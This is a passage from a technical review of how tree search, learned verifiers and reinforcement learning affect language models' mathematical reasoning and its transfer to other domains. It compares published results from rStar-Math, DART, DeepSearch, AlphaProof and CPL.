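The solutions deteriorated faster than the answers. In one iGSM problem, each marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands, so a trace that adds the manatees where it should add the glands still gets the right total. At 15 operations, 0.5% of correct answers came with an invalid trace, and at 23 operations 31.6% did. Nearly half of the invalid traces at 23 operations were too badly formed for the checking program to parse. Most of the rest looked sound and had correct arithmetic but used the wrong quantities.

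A tree search that rewards correct final answers would accept all of these traces as successes. If real competition problems behave similarly, the training data become less reliable on the problems that are hardest for the model. The size of the effect may not carry over, because all iGSM quantities are whole numbers from 0 to 22, so two errors often cancel out, whereas an AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999.

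Invalid traces can still be useful training data. Puduppully and colleagues also trained a model on traces in which they had scrambled the words in the first 10% of sentences. None of the model's own traces passed the check, yet it scored 60.1% at 23 operations, about the same as the standard model. When they scrambled the first 30%, the score fell to 27.8%. A policy can therefore get better at reaching answers without getting better at writing valid solutions, and benchmarks that score only the final answer don't show the difference.

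In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a much sharper limit on what models learn by imitation. Each of their problems applies a series of simple functions to a string of letters, and the problem's depth is the number of functions. They sampled ten solutions to each depth-3 problem and fine-tuned a language model on those with the right answer. The model scored 4.8% on depth-4 problems with combinations of functions absent from training. Reinforcement learning on depth-3 problems, with a reward only for the right final string, then raised this score to 42.6%.

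Extra training alone does not explain the improvement. The same amount of reinforcement learning on single functions raised the score to only 14.8%, so the model needed practice in combining functions. In a separate experiment with depths 2 and 3, much of the fine-tuned model's apparent skill was familiarity with particular combinations. It scored 83% on depth-3 combinations it had seen and 22% on new ones. After reinforcement learning, the scores were 98% and 55%.

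The iGSM models also learned by imitation, yet they did far better on longer problems than Kong and colleagues' model. This is likely in part because they trained on every length up to 15, with a constant supply of new problems, while Kong and colleagues' model trained only on depth 3 in the main experiment. Variety in the training problems may matter as much as the training method. rStar-Math's training problems were varied, and in each of several rounds its policy learned from the previous policy's successful attempts, which resembles reinforcement learning more than a single round of imitation does. Kong and colleagues' result is a reason for caution about fine-tuning on correct traces, but it does not predict how rStar-Math would perform on longer problems.

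Their theory helps to explain why practice on successful attempts can improve a model. Suppose a useful step appears in a share $p$ of its attempts at a problem. Attempts with the step succeed at rate $r_1$, attempts without it succeed at rate $r_0$, and the overall success rate is $r = p\,r_1 + (1-p)\,r_0$. Among successful attempts, the step is more common by

$$\Pr(\text{step} \mid \text{success}) - p = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(r_1 - r_0)}{r}$$

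If a reasoning step appears in 10% of a model's attempts and raises the success rate from 20% to 60%, it appears in 25% of the successful attempts. Training on those attempts therefore makes the step more likely next time. But if the model never produces the step, training cannot reinforce it. The same is true when the successes come from a tree search. To learn from problems beyond its current ability, a model first needs some way of solving them occasionally.

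### Learning from failed attempts

Plain sampling is a slow way to find these occasional successes. If a model solves a problem with probability $q$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is $1-(1-q)^k$. With $q$ at 1%, eight attempts give a chance of less than 8%. Aichberger, Goliński and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems*, start instead from a failed attempt and change it at a promising point. Their method, DART, divides the failed trace into steps and scores step $j$ by

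$$u_j = -\frac{1}{j}\,\log \pi_\theta(s_j \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{j-1})$$

where $s_j$ is the step and $x$ is the problem. The score is high for steps to which the model gave a low probability, and dividing by $j$ favours early steps, where a change affects more of the solution. At up to four of the highest-scoring steps, the model writes two alternatives that are meant to follow a different approach. It sees the correct answer while writing each alternative, but not while completing the solution. DART keeps the new traces that end in the right answer. It branches like a tree search but does not keep running scores or return to promising branches.

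Aichberger and colleagues compared DART with sampling on 6,200 problems that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model from Meta, had failed with its most probable solution. With about eight completed traces per problem, DART solved 48% of the problems and sampling solved 35%. DART used an estimated 39% more computation per problem, so the two methods used nearly the same amount of computation for each problem they solved. DART's main advantage was that it produced a larger and harder training set from the same number of attempts.

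They then fine-tuned the model on the traces from each method. The table shows the results on the AIME exams of 2022–23 and 2024–25 after training on problems from two collections, OpenMathInstruct-2 and DeepMath-103K. A problem counts as solved if the model's most probable solution or any of 32 sampled ones is correct, so these scores are not comparable with the single-answer scores above.

| Traces used for fine-tuning | OpenMath: 2022–23 (%) | OpenMath: 2024–25 (%) | DeepMath: 2022–23 (%) | DeepMath: 2024–25 (%) |
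|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9 | 16.9 | 15.9 | 16.9 |
| Most probable solutions that were correct | 19.6 | 23.5 | 22.6 | 22.6 |
| The same, plus sampled solutions | 21.7 | 23.1 | 22.9 | 23.0 |
| The same, plus DART solutions | 24.3 | 28.1 | 24.9 | 23.7 |

The second row gives the most direct evidence about transfer to harder problems. Fine-tuning only on problems that the model could already solve with its most probable solution raised the AIME scores by an average of 5.7 points. DART's full training set raised them by 8.8 points, so about two-thirds of the improvement on these hard exams could be achieved without training on solutions to problems that the model had initially failed.

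Both gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Aichberger and colleagues saved several versions of each model during training and reported whichever scored best on each test, whereas the untrained model had only one version. This matters less for the comparison between DART and sampling, but DART's lead averages only 2.6 points, or between one and two problems in each 60-problem test. The researchers also trained each model only once, and DART produced more training examples than sampling. The results are consistent with a benefit from solving harder training problems but do not establish its size.

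### Tree search inside reinforcement learning

Wu and colleagues' system, DeepSearch, runs MCTS during reinforcement learning to deal with problems the model has not solved. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no success to reward when every attempt at a problem fails. DeepSearch therefore concentrates on problems that the model solves in fewer than a quarter of attempts. The model gets four attempts at each problem, so these are the problems it fails every time.

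The search also scores each step separately, so training can treat steps in the same trace differently. To choose where to continue, it compares unfinished branches across the whole tree instead of working down from the root each time. If it finds no correct solution, it selects the wrong trace the model was most confident in, and training steers the model away from that trace. The program stores correct solutions so it doesn't have to search for them again.

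Wu and colleagues started with a 1.5B model already trained for 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning. DeepSearch raised its average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 61.70% to 62.95%, without search at test time. The gains were 1.9 points on AIME 2024, 2.5 on AIME 2025 and 0.3 on MATH, where the model was already above 92%.

Unlike the rStar-Math experiments, this study includes a control with equal computing time. DeepSearch took 330 GPU hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). Continuing ordinary reinforcement learning raised the average to 61.78% after about as many GPU hours and to 62.02% after 1,883. Search thus seems to have used the computing time more effectively, although its advantage is about one percentage point.

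That advantage also depended on how the method was designed. A basic version of MCTS lowered the average to 60.27%, below the starting score, so adding tree search to training is evidently not enough by itself to improve performance on hard problems. When Wu and colleagues used the full method but picked a random wrong trace instead of the most confident one, the average was 62.09%, about what longer ordinary training achieved. They compared these designs on the same six benchmarks used for the main result, so some of the full method's lead may come from choosing the design that happened to suit those tests.

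### Formal proofs and training at test time

The systems described so far accept a solution if its final answer is right. AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, must instead produce a complete proof that a computer can check. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes the system, which writes proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics whose core program checks that the conclusion follows from the accepted axioms.

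Each step in AlphaProof's search is a tactic, a command that changes what remains to be proved. A 3-billion-parameter network proposes tactics and estimates how many more the proof will need. Some tactics split a goal into several parts that must all be proved. The search then scores the position by its hardest part, the one with the longest expected proof, and tends to work on that part first. In rStar-Math's tree, by contrast, one successful branch is always enough.

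Formal checking removes the problem of right answers with faulty reasoning. It also allows training on problems without known answers, because AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove a statement and Lean will check the result. DeepMind used a version of its Gemini model to translate about 1 million problems written in ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. Many of these statements differ from the original problems, but they are still valid exercises.

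The main training took about 80,000 TPU days (TPUs are Google's AI processors). By the end, AlphaProof could solve about 30% of past non-geometry IMO problems with only 300 steps of search. Earlier versions did not reach that level even with far more search, so the network had learned something that search could not easily replace. Hubert and colleagues removed problems similar to the test problems from the translated training set and excluded Lean code from the first stage of training, but that stage could still have included discussions of old IMO problems in ordinary language.

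For problems that remain unsolved, AlphaProof can continue training at test time. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the target problem, including special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results. For example, if the target is a statement about all whole numbers, a variant might cover only the even ones. AlphaProof then repeats its reinforcement learning on the variants and the target, so that what it learns from the easier variants can help with the original. The table shows the share of problems solved with different amounts of computing. Some of these problems come from the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates.

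| Method and average computing per problem | Past IMO problems (%) | Putnam problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU minutes | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search, 12 TPU hours | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU days | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU days | 58.3 | 56.1 |

This is direct evidence that practice on related problems can help a system solve ones it had failed to solve before. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from learning. Even the smaller training run used 100 times as much computing as the longest search in the table, and AlphaProof kept attempting the target problem throughout. To separate the effect of learning from that of extra attempts, we would need a search that used the same amount of computing. The training is also specific to the chosen targets, so success on them does not mean that the network has become better at hard problems in general.

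The 2024 IMO tested AlphaProof on new problems, because DeepMind stopped the main training before the organisers released them. Specialists translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand, and Gemini proposed up to 500 candidates for each problem that asked for an answer. After two to three days of training on variants of each problem, AlphaProof proved three of the five, including one that only five human contestants had solved. It failed on both combinatorics problems. It was also weaker at combinatorics on past IMO problems, solving 20.3% even after training on variants, compared with 72.6% in algebra and 75.7% in number theory.

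## Whether the verifier and search still work on unfamiliar problems

Part of rStar-Math's reported gain comes from using the verifier and search at test time. If the verifier is reliable only on the kinds of problems it was trained on, this part of the gain could disappear on other kinds of problems, even if the policy has learned reasoning that generalizes.

### How much the verifier contributes

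Guan and colleagues isolated the verifier's contribution by keeping the round-one policy fixed and pairing it with the verifier from each of the four rounds. The search produced 16 traces per problem on the AIME and AMC, and eight on the other benchmarks.

| Policy | Verifier | MATH (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | AMC 2023 (%) | OlympiadBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | None | 69.6 | 3.3 | 30.0 | 34.7 |
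| Round 1 | Round 1 | 75.2 | 10.0 | 57.5 | 35.7 |
| Round 1 | Round 2 | 84.1 | 26.7 | 75.0 | 52.7 |
| Round 1 | Round 3 | 85.2 | 33.3 | 77.5 | 59.5 |
| Round 1 | Round 4 | 87.0 | 43.3 | 77.5 | 61.5 |
| Round 4 | None | 78.4 | 26.7 | 47.5 | 47.1 |
| Round 4 | Round 4 | 89.4 | 50.0 | 87.5 | 65.3 |
| Round 4 | Round 4, with 64 traces | 90.0 | 53.3 | 87.5 | 65.6 |

The round-one policy solves one of the 30 AIME problems by itself and 13 with the round-four verifier, five more than the round-four policy solves by itself. Search helps little on OlympiadBench when the verifier is poor. It adds 1 point with the first verifier and 26.8 with the fourth.

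The verifier also narrows the gap between models of different sizes. On MATH, the four final policies score between 68.0% and 78.4% alone, and between 86.4% and 90.0% with the same verifier and 64 traces. On OlympiadBench, the range narrows from 10.5 points to 5.3. However, all four policies learned from traces by the same model and so probably write similar solutions, which means these results don't show that the verifier could judge solutions in an unfamiliar style.

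This performance requires many tokens because the system generates 32 candidates at each step and discards most of them. It uses an average of 5,453 tokens to produce one trace on MATH and 15,693 on the AIME, so 64 traces for one AIME problem require about a million tokens. With 64 traces instead of 16, the system solved one more AIME problem.

These tests don't show how the verifier performs on problems unlike its training data. It trained on the same large collection of problems as the policy, which included olympiad problems. Its training compares right traces with wrong ones, so it could use only problems on which the search had produced both. As the search solved more hard problems in later rounds, more of them could enter the training set. The verifier may therefore have become more useful on the AIME and OlympiadBench because it had trained on similar problems.

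### Why more search can find more errors

At test time the search relies on the verifier's scores, and a solution with a high score can still be wrong. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, a paper about combining cheap scores with expensive checks, makes this distinction precise. For a problem $x$, *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) defines

$$h_x(r) = \Pr(V_x = 1 \mid R_x = r)$$

where $R_x$ is the score that a learned model gives to a solution and $V_x$ is 1 if the solution is really correct. Looking for higher scores helps as long as $h_x(r)$ keeps rising with $r$. If the very highest scores belong mostly to wrong solutions that the verifier misjudges, a more thorough search will find more of those.

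A simple model shows the effect. Suppose each sampled solution is correct with probability $c$. With probability $f$ it is wrong in a way that earns a higher score than any correct solution, and all other wrong solutions score below the correct ones. The system then submits a right answer only if its $N$ samples include at least one correct solution and no misleading one, which has probability

$$(1-f)^N - (1-c-f)^N$$

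The table shows the chance of success when $c$ is 20%.

| Samples | Perfect check | $f$ = 2% | $f$ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 59% | 55% | 42% |
| 16 | 97% | 71% | 18% |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 27% | 0.1% |

Extra samples never hurt when the verifier is perfect, but with an imperfect one they help at first and then do harm, sooner if the verifier makes more errors. Unfamiliar problems would plausibly raise the error rate $f$, so the best amount of search would be smaller and search would help less. This model of search is deliberately harsh because it assumes that verifiers always rank their worst mistakes first, which real ones don't always do. rStar-Math's scores on MATH, the AIME and OlympiadBench level off at around 64 traces but do not collapse.

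Another weakness of tree search is that the verifier can discard a good solution before it is complete. If the verifier has a 95% chance of keeping a good partial solution at each of ten steps, that solution survives all ten about 60% of the time. Best-of-N sampling avoids this risk because it generates $N$ complete solutions and submits the one with the highest score. MCTS reduces the risk by sometimes returning to branches with low scores.

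### Training without the hardest problems

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) tested whether verifiers become less useful on problems harder than those they were trained on. They used the MATH benchmark, which has five difficulty levels. In one experiment, they trained both the policy and the verifier on Levels 1 to 4 and tested them on Level 5. In another, they trained on every level except Level 4 and tested on Level 4, which was unfamiliar but easier than the hardest training problems.

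Yu and colleagues used step-level beam search rather than MCTS. The search keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, generates eight continuations for each, and uses the verifier to choose which to keep. It never returns to a branch it has dropped. They compared it with repeated sampling, which generates the same number of complete solutions independently, and measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct.

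The experiments used two kinds of verifier. An outcome-supervised value model estimates the chance that a partial solution will lead to the right answer, while a process reward model assesses whether each step is correct. The table shows coverage with search minus coverage with repeated sampling for DeepSeekMath 7B, in percentage points, so positive numbers favour search.

| Test level | Level included in training | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process model, 1 solution | Process model, 32 solutions |
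|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Yes | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| 4 | No | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| 5 | Yes | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| 5 | No | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Search does better than repeated sampling when each produces one solution, but worse when each produces 32. On MATH, when training included every difficulty level, repeated sampling overtook search with the value model at four solutions, for both DeepSeekMath and Mistral 7B. On GSM8K, search with the process model led by more than 20 points at one solution but was behind at 16 solutions.

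The results for one solution are the most relevant to ordinary use, because coverage then equals the accuracy of the submitted answer. Leaving Level 5 out of training reduced the value model's benefit from 7.0 points to 1.2, as the argument predicts, but raised the process model's from 2.5 points to 5.0. At 32 solutions, leaving out a level increased the value model's deficit by 6.5 to 8.9 points and the process model's by only 1.3 to 2.3. The evidence that unfamiliarity worsens results therefore comes mainly from the value model. Leaving out a level also reduces the amount of training data, which could explain part of the difference.

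Coverage with 32 solutions also exaggerates the practical disadvantage of search, because a user without an answer key still has to choose one of the 32, and repeated sampling alone provides no way to do that. Beam search tends to produce solutions that share their early steps, so it explores fewer approaches. However, the comparison favors search by leaving out the extra computation it uses to generate eight candidate steps for every one it keeps.

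To find out why searches with the value model failed, Yu and colleagues completed each partial solution several times and called it viable if any completion reached the right answer. In about 80% of failures on MATH, the policy had produced viable partial solutions at every step, but at some step the verifier had rejected all the viable ones. The share was similar on the held-out levels, at 84% for Level 4 and 81% for Level 5.

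Choosing partial solutions partly at random worked better than always taking the highest-scoring ones. On the held-out Level 5 problems, a nearly random choice raised the share of selection steps that kept a viable solution by 11.2 points. The gain was 6.1 points on the ordinary MATH test and 1.6 on GSM8K. This suggests that the verifier's rankings were least useful on the unfamiliar problems, although random choice may also have helped by keeping more varied solutions.

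### Monte Carlo tree search against best-of-N

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested MCTS on 23 sets of mathematics problems. The policy was Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and the verifier was the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter process reward model.

Best-of-N with eight solutions solved an average of 72.7% of problems, and MCTS solved 71.2%. The difference was not statistically significant, but MCTS generated considerably more tokens. A majority vote over eight answers, which needs no verifier, scored 71.4%. At least one of the eight solutions was correct on 79.8% of problems, so on about 7% of problems the policy found a correct answer that the verifier did not select.

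The verifier's scores were also less informative earlier in a solution. Their correlation with the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end, but about 0.37 ten steps earlier. The correlation was higher on GSM8K and MATH, which the verifier was trained on, than on the other problem sets. Some of those other sets are also harder, so difficulty may explain part of the gap.

These findings seem to conflict with rStar-Math's. Guan and colleagues compared their system with an outcome reward model that chose among complete solutions. On OlympiadBench, the outcome model reached 55.1% and their system 65.3%. On the AIME, the outcome model solved eight problems, no more than the policy alone, while the full system solved 15. But the comparison changes both the verifier and the search, so it doesn't show that tree search beats best-of-N with the same verifier. rStar-Math also trained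 its verifier on its own policy's traces, whereas Cinquin and colleagues used an existing one.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, found that MCTS was the most effective of four methods when computing power was plentiful, while best-of-N did better when time was short. They tested the methods on problems from MATH, which was also the source of much of their verifiers' training data. Verifiers are most likely to be reliable on such familiar problems, so the result suggests that tree search may be worth the computation when the verifier is reliable.

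### New problem sources and new proofs

A verifier can choose right answers without being able to find mistakes. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find them. The model must identify the first wrong step in a solution or judge that every step is right. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on solutions with errors and on solutions without them, so a model that approves everything scores zero.

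*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on the Qwen team, 2025) uses ProcessBench to compare three ways of labelling a verifier's training data. The first verifier learned from rollout labels, which count a step as correct if any of eight continuations from it reaches the right answer. The second learned from a language model's judgments of the steps in the same solutions. The third learned from human labels on MATH problems only. The table shows their ProcessBench scores for four problem sources, including Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems.

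| Source of labels | Training examples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 |
| Language model | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 |
| Humans | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |

The verifier trained on rollout labels did best on grade-school problems and worst on olympiad problems. On OlympiadBench it located only 12.7% of the errors and reported errors in more than half of the correct solutions. A likely reason is that all eight continuations often fail on a hard problem even when they start from a sound step, so the step is labeled wrong in the training data. This result is relevant to rStar-Math because tree search also estimates a step's value from rollouts. However, Guan and colleagues use rollouts to rank steps, and they evaluate their verifier by the answers it selects.

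When Zhang and colleagues used the same three verifiers to choose among eight solutions, the order reversed. The verifier trained on rollout labels averaged 65.9% across seven benchmarks, and the one trained on human labels averaged 64.9%. Both did worse than a majority vote, which scored 66.2%. The team then kept only examples on which the rollouts and the language model agreed about where the error was. The 7-billion-parameter verifier they trained on these examples and released scored 67.5 on the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench, and it beat majority voting by 1.4 points when choosing among eight solutions. Better labels can therefore improve performance on unfamiliar problem sources without changing the verifier's design.

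*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a more demanding test. It uses solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for 80 problems from recent olympiads. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps of the 200 solutions that remained after filtering. Most of the problems ask for a proof or another open-ended response, so a verifier cannot simply check a solution against a remembered answer.

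The Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter process reward model scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on the same kind of task in *Hard2Verify*, where random guessing would score 50. The weaker language models in the study marked almost every step as correct. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only one input, and the verifier Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step. *Hard2Verify* has harder problems, solutions written by stronger models, and stricter marking, any of which could have contributed to the Qwen model's lower score. A step counts as wrong if it lacks enough justification or depends on an earlier mistake. Process reward models that estimate whether a step will lead to the right answer were not built to apply that standard.

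### From mathematics to code and physics

Chen and colleagues found that a verifier trained on one subject can transfer to another. They trained one process reward model on mathematics and another on code, then used each to choose the best of eight programs that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct wrote for each task in four programming benchmarks.

| Method | HumanEval+ (%) | MBPP+ (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | BigCodeBench (%) |
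|---|---|---|---|---|
| One program | 81.1 | 72.2 | 14.2 | 49.0 |
| Majority vote | 81.5 | 73.7 | 15.6 | 50.7 |
| Verifier trained on mathematics | 86.0 | 77.3 | 22.6 | 54.2 |
| Verifier trained on code | 84.2 | 78.6 | 18.7 | 52.3 |

The mathematics verifier beat majority voting on all four benchmarks and beat the code verifier on three. This is evidence that verifiers can work outside their training subject. However, both verifiers began as general Qwen2.5 models, which had probably seen a lot of code in pretraining. The code verifier may also be a weak comparison, because a language model labelled its training data, while the mathematics data included human labels. With a 32-billion-parameter policy, the mathematics verifier's lead over majority voting shrank on three of the four benchmarks, to between 0.7 and 2.1 points.

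*Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results for this type of verifier, which outputs only a score. Khalifa and colleagues trained one on a large set of human-labelled mathematics solutions and used it to choose answers to 86 graduate-level physics questions from GPQA. Its accuracy fell substantially when the number of candidates reached 32, as the argument about search predicts. Chen and colleagues chose among only eight programs, so their verifier had fewer misleading solutions to select. The Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter verifier also did poorly on coding tasks in Khalifa and colleagues' study. Transfer to other subjects seems to depend on the verifier and on how many candidates it judges.

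### Ways to make verification more reliable

Guan and colleagues compared their preference-trained verifier with one trained to predict Q-values, using the same policy and training data. The preference-trained verifier scored 89.4% on MATH and 65.3% on OlympiadBench, compared with 88.2% and 62.9% for the Q-value verifier. The preference-trained verifier also solved one more problem on each of the AIME and AMC sets. These small gains come from familiar kinds of problems, so they provide little evidence about unfamiliar ones.

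Retrieval gives the verifier examples similar to the problem it is judging. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes unfamiliar questions from unfamiliar steps, which can arise even on a familiar question if a different model writes the solution. The system first finds questions with a similar meaning, then searches their solutions for steps like the one being judged. It adds these questions and steps to the verifier's prompt.

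Retrieval raised the verifier's average ProcessBench score from 59.9 to 65.8. The verifier improved on every source, but it gained 9.0 points on GSM8K and only 6.4 on Omni-MATH and 4.4 on OlympiadBench. The gap between the easiest source and the hardest grew from 14.7 points to 17.3. Retrieval also depends on useful examples, which are least likely to be available for a new kind of problem.

A reasoning verifier writes out its own analysis of each step before giving a verdict. Khalifa and colleagues built one, ThinkPRM, by fine-tuning models that already produced long chains of reasoning. They used only 1,000 written checks of mathematics solutions, chosen because every verdict matched the human labels. With 32 candidates, ThinkPRM outperformed the score-only verifier by about 8 points on the physics questions (roughly seven questions) and by 4.5 points on 200 coding problems (roughly nine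 problems). The base model's general knowledge probably matters here, since ThinkPRM can have learned little of what it uses from the mathematics checks.

Verifiers that reason also did better in *Hard2Verify*. GPT-5 scored 69.7 at finding the first error, nearly twice the score of the Qwen team's best process reward model. Changing the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, from low to high raised its score for judging individual steps from 61.5 to 74.6. Taking a majority vote over several short checks by the smaller gpt-oss-20B barely helped. However, longer reasoning increases the compute needed for search and introduces errors. Khalifa and colleagues found that once ThinkPRM judged a step to be wrong, it became more likely to reject later steps too.

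Exact checkers, such as Lean, which AlphaProof uses, prevent a wrong solution from being chosen because it scored highly. Yu and colleagues note that in such settings accuracy equals coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sampled solution is correct, so their results for 32 solutions apply directly. A search that discards good partial solutions can still do worse than independent attempts, because the checker can only verify proofs that the search completes.

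The verifier's errors can affect training even when the final check is sound. In rStar-Math's later rounds, the verifier influences which correct solutions the search finds and which ones the next policy learns from. *VeriGate* (2026) limits how much a process reward model's scores can influence reinforcement learning, but warns that systematic biases in those scores can still shape the result. Its experiments cover only mathematics.

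Exact checks are harder to obtain outside formal proof. For programming, Guan and colleagues suggest extensive test cases, which can miss errors on inputs they don't cover. For general reasoning, they propose human labels or checks by another language model, but that model can also be wrong.

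## Results on tasks outside mathematics

All seven of rStar-Math's benchmarks test mathematics. Guan and colleagues suggest that their method can extend to code and commonsense reasoning, but this would require running the search on problems from those fields and retraining the model. To test transfer, researchers have to train a model on mathematics and then give it tasks from other fields, without a search or verifier to help it answer.

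Few of the systems described so far were tested for transfer from mathematics to other domains. Some papers report gains on science questions after training on science questions, or gains that come from searching at test time. The most direct test of transfer is in work on critical plan step learning (*CPL*), where Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained DeepSeekMath-Base on GSM8K and MATH alone and then tested it on code, science and general reasoning. This 7-billion-parameter model had already learned from a large amount of mathematical text in pretraining.

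### How CPL searches over plans

Each node of the tree adds a piece of working in rStar-Math, but a step of a plan in CPL, where only the last node contains the full calculation. For the problem about multiples of 3 or 5, a plan might be to count each group, find the numbers in both, and then combine the counts. The figures 33, 19 and 6 would appear only in the final step.

Wang and colleagues argue that formulas and code are tied to a particular subject, while a plan can apply to many. For example, looking for members of both groups would also explain why customers on two lists get two bills. They expect a search over plans to explore more varied ideas, since two solutions can be worded differently and still follow the same approach.

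The training data contained about 15,000 questions with final answers but no human-written solutions. The first of two rounds used 5,000 of the questions, with 200 search passes per question, and the second used all of them, with 100 passes per question. A separate value model estimated how promising each unfinished plan was. In each round, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on up to four correct solutions per question, then trained it on pairs of plan steps from the same point in the tree, one with a positive value and one with a negative value.

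For this second stage they devised a loss called Step-APO (step-level advantage preference optimisation), which adds one term to the DPO loss. Let $V_w$ be the search's value for the plan after the preferred step $a_w$, and $V_l$ its value after the rejected step $a_l$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Step-APO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(a_w) - \log \rho(a_l)] - [V_w - V_l]\big)$$

averaged over all pairs. The other symbols have the same meanings as in DPO, except that the probabilities in $\rho$ now depend on the earlier steps as well as on the problem.

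The new term makes training push harder on pairs with a large difference in value. The strength of the push is proportional to

$$\sigma\big([V_w - V_l] - \beta\,[\log \rho(a_w) - \log \rho(a_l)]\big)$$

In ordinary DPO, which has no value term, the push starts at 1/2 for every pair and falls as the model learns the preference. Suppose steps A and B from the worked tree were plan steps, with values of 1/3 and −1/3. With $\beta = 0.3$, the setting in CPL, the push starts at 0.66 and falls to 1/2 only when the probability of A relative to B is about nine times what it was in the reference model. If the values were 0.05 and −0.05, the push would fall to 1/2 when that relative probability was 1.4 times what it was in the reference model.

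The extra term comes from the theory of reinforcement learning. If training penalises departures from the reference model, the best possible policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s)$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward for taking step $a$ from state $s$, and $s'$ is the state that follows. Wang and colleagues solve this for the reward and assume that the preference between two steps depends on the difference between their rewards. Both steps start from the same state, so $V(s)$ cancels and the Step-APO loss remains. The derivation has a gap, because it ranks steps by immediate reward while the search ranks them by long-run value, and an unfinished plan normally earns no immediate reward. The case for the loss therefore rests on how well it works.

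### CPL's scores outside mathematics

Wang and colleagues compared CPL with two other methods that start from DeepSeekMath-Base, Self-Explore and AlphaMath. Self-Explore finds the first wrong step in a solution and trains the model to prefer a better one. It learns from human-written solutions and does not use tree search. For AlphaMath, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024, *AlphaMath Almost Zero*) used MCTS to search over solutions to the same 15,000 questions and fine-tuned the model on correct ones.

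The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly. MMLU-STEM is the science, technology, engineering and mathematics part of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The last column is the average gain over the base model, in percentage points.

| Model | HumanEval | GPQA | ARC-C | BBH | MMLU-STEM | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40.9 | 25.8 | 52.1 | 58.8 | 52.7 | – |
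| Self-Explore | 41.5 | 33.8 | 54.0 | 60.0 | 54.0 | +2.6 |
| AlphaMath | 49.4 | 33.3 | 53.4 | 56.6 | 55.3 | +3.6 |
| CPL | 53.1 | 34.3 | 56.1 | 60.5 | 54.9 | +5.7 |

CPL improved on all five benchmarks outside mathematics. Its average gain on them was about two-thirds of its average gain in mathematics, where it improved by 6.5 points on MATH and 10.5 on GSM8K. AlphaMath improved on four benchmarks but lost 2.2 points on BBH, or about 140 of the benchmark's 6,511 problems.

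CPL made its two largest gains on the two smallest tests, solving 20 more of HumanEval's 164 programming tasks and 17 more of the 198 GPQA questions. On Huan and colleagues' Transferability Index, CPL would score about 89 for the five benchmarks together but only 28 for ARC-C, BBH and MMLU-STEM. MMLU-STEM includes several mathematics subjects, so part of the gain there may not be transfer.

The GPQA result is hard to interpret because the base model scored about 25%, the level of random guessing with four options. All three methods then answered 15 to 17 more questions correctly. The cause of this improvement is unclear, but it did not require plans or tree search.

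Learning the expected answer format is less likely to explain these gains than it was to explain the ACPBench result. For every test except HumanEval, the prompt contained between 3 and 25 worked examples, so the base model could see how to answer. The testing software that Wang and colleagues used normally scores ARC-C and MMLU by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers, without asking for a written solution. If they kept these settings, CPL's gains on those two tests cannot come from writing out a better plan before answering.

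Wang and colleagues used BBH and GPQA, along with MATH, to decide how many plan pairs and solution pairs to include in the training data, so BBH and GPQA were not completely independent tests. More plan pairs improved the scores in mathematics and elsewhere, while more solution pairs lowered them. The final method therefore used all the plan pairs and one solution pair from each point in the tree, which may have favoured CPL on those two benchmarks. Wang and colleagues do not describe using HumanEval or ARC-C to choose the training data, which makes the gains there somewhat stronger evidence of transfer.

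### What is left for search to explain

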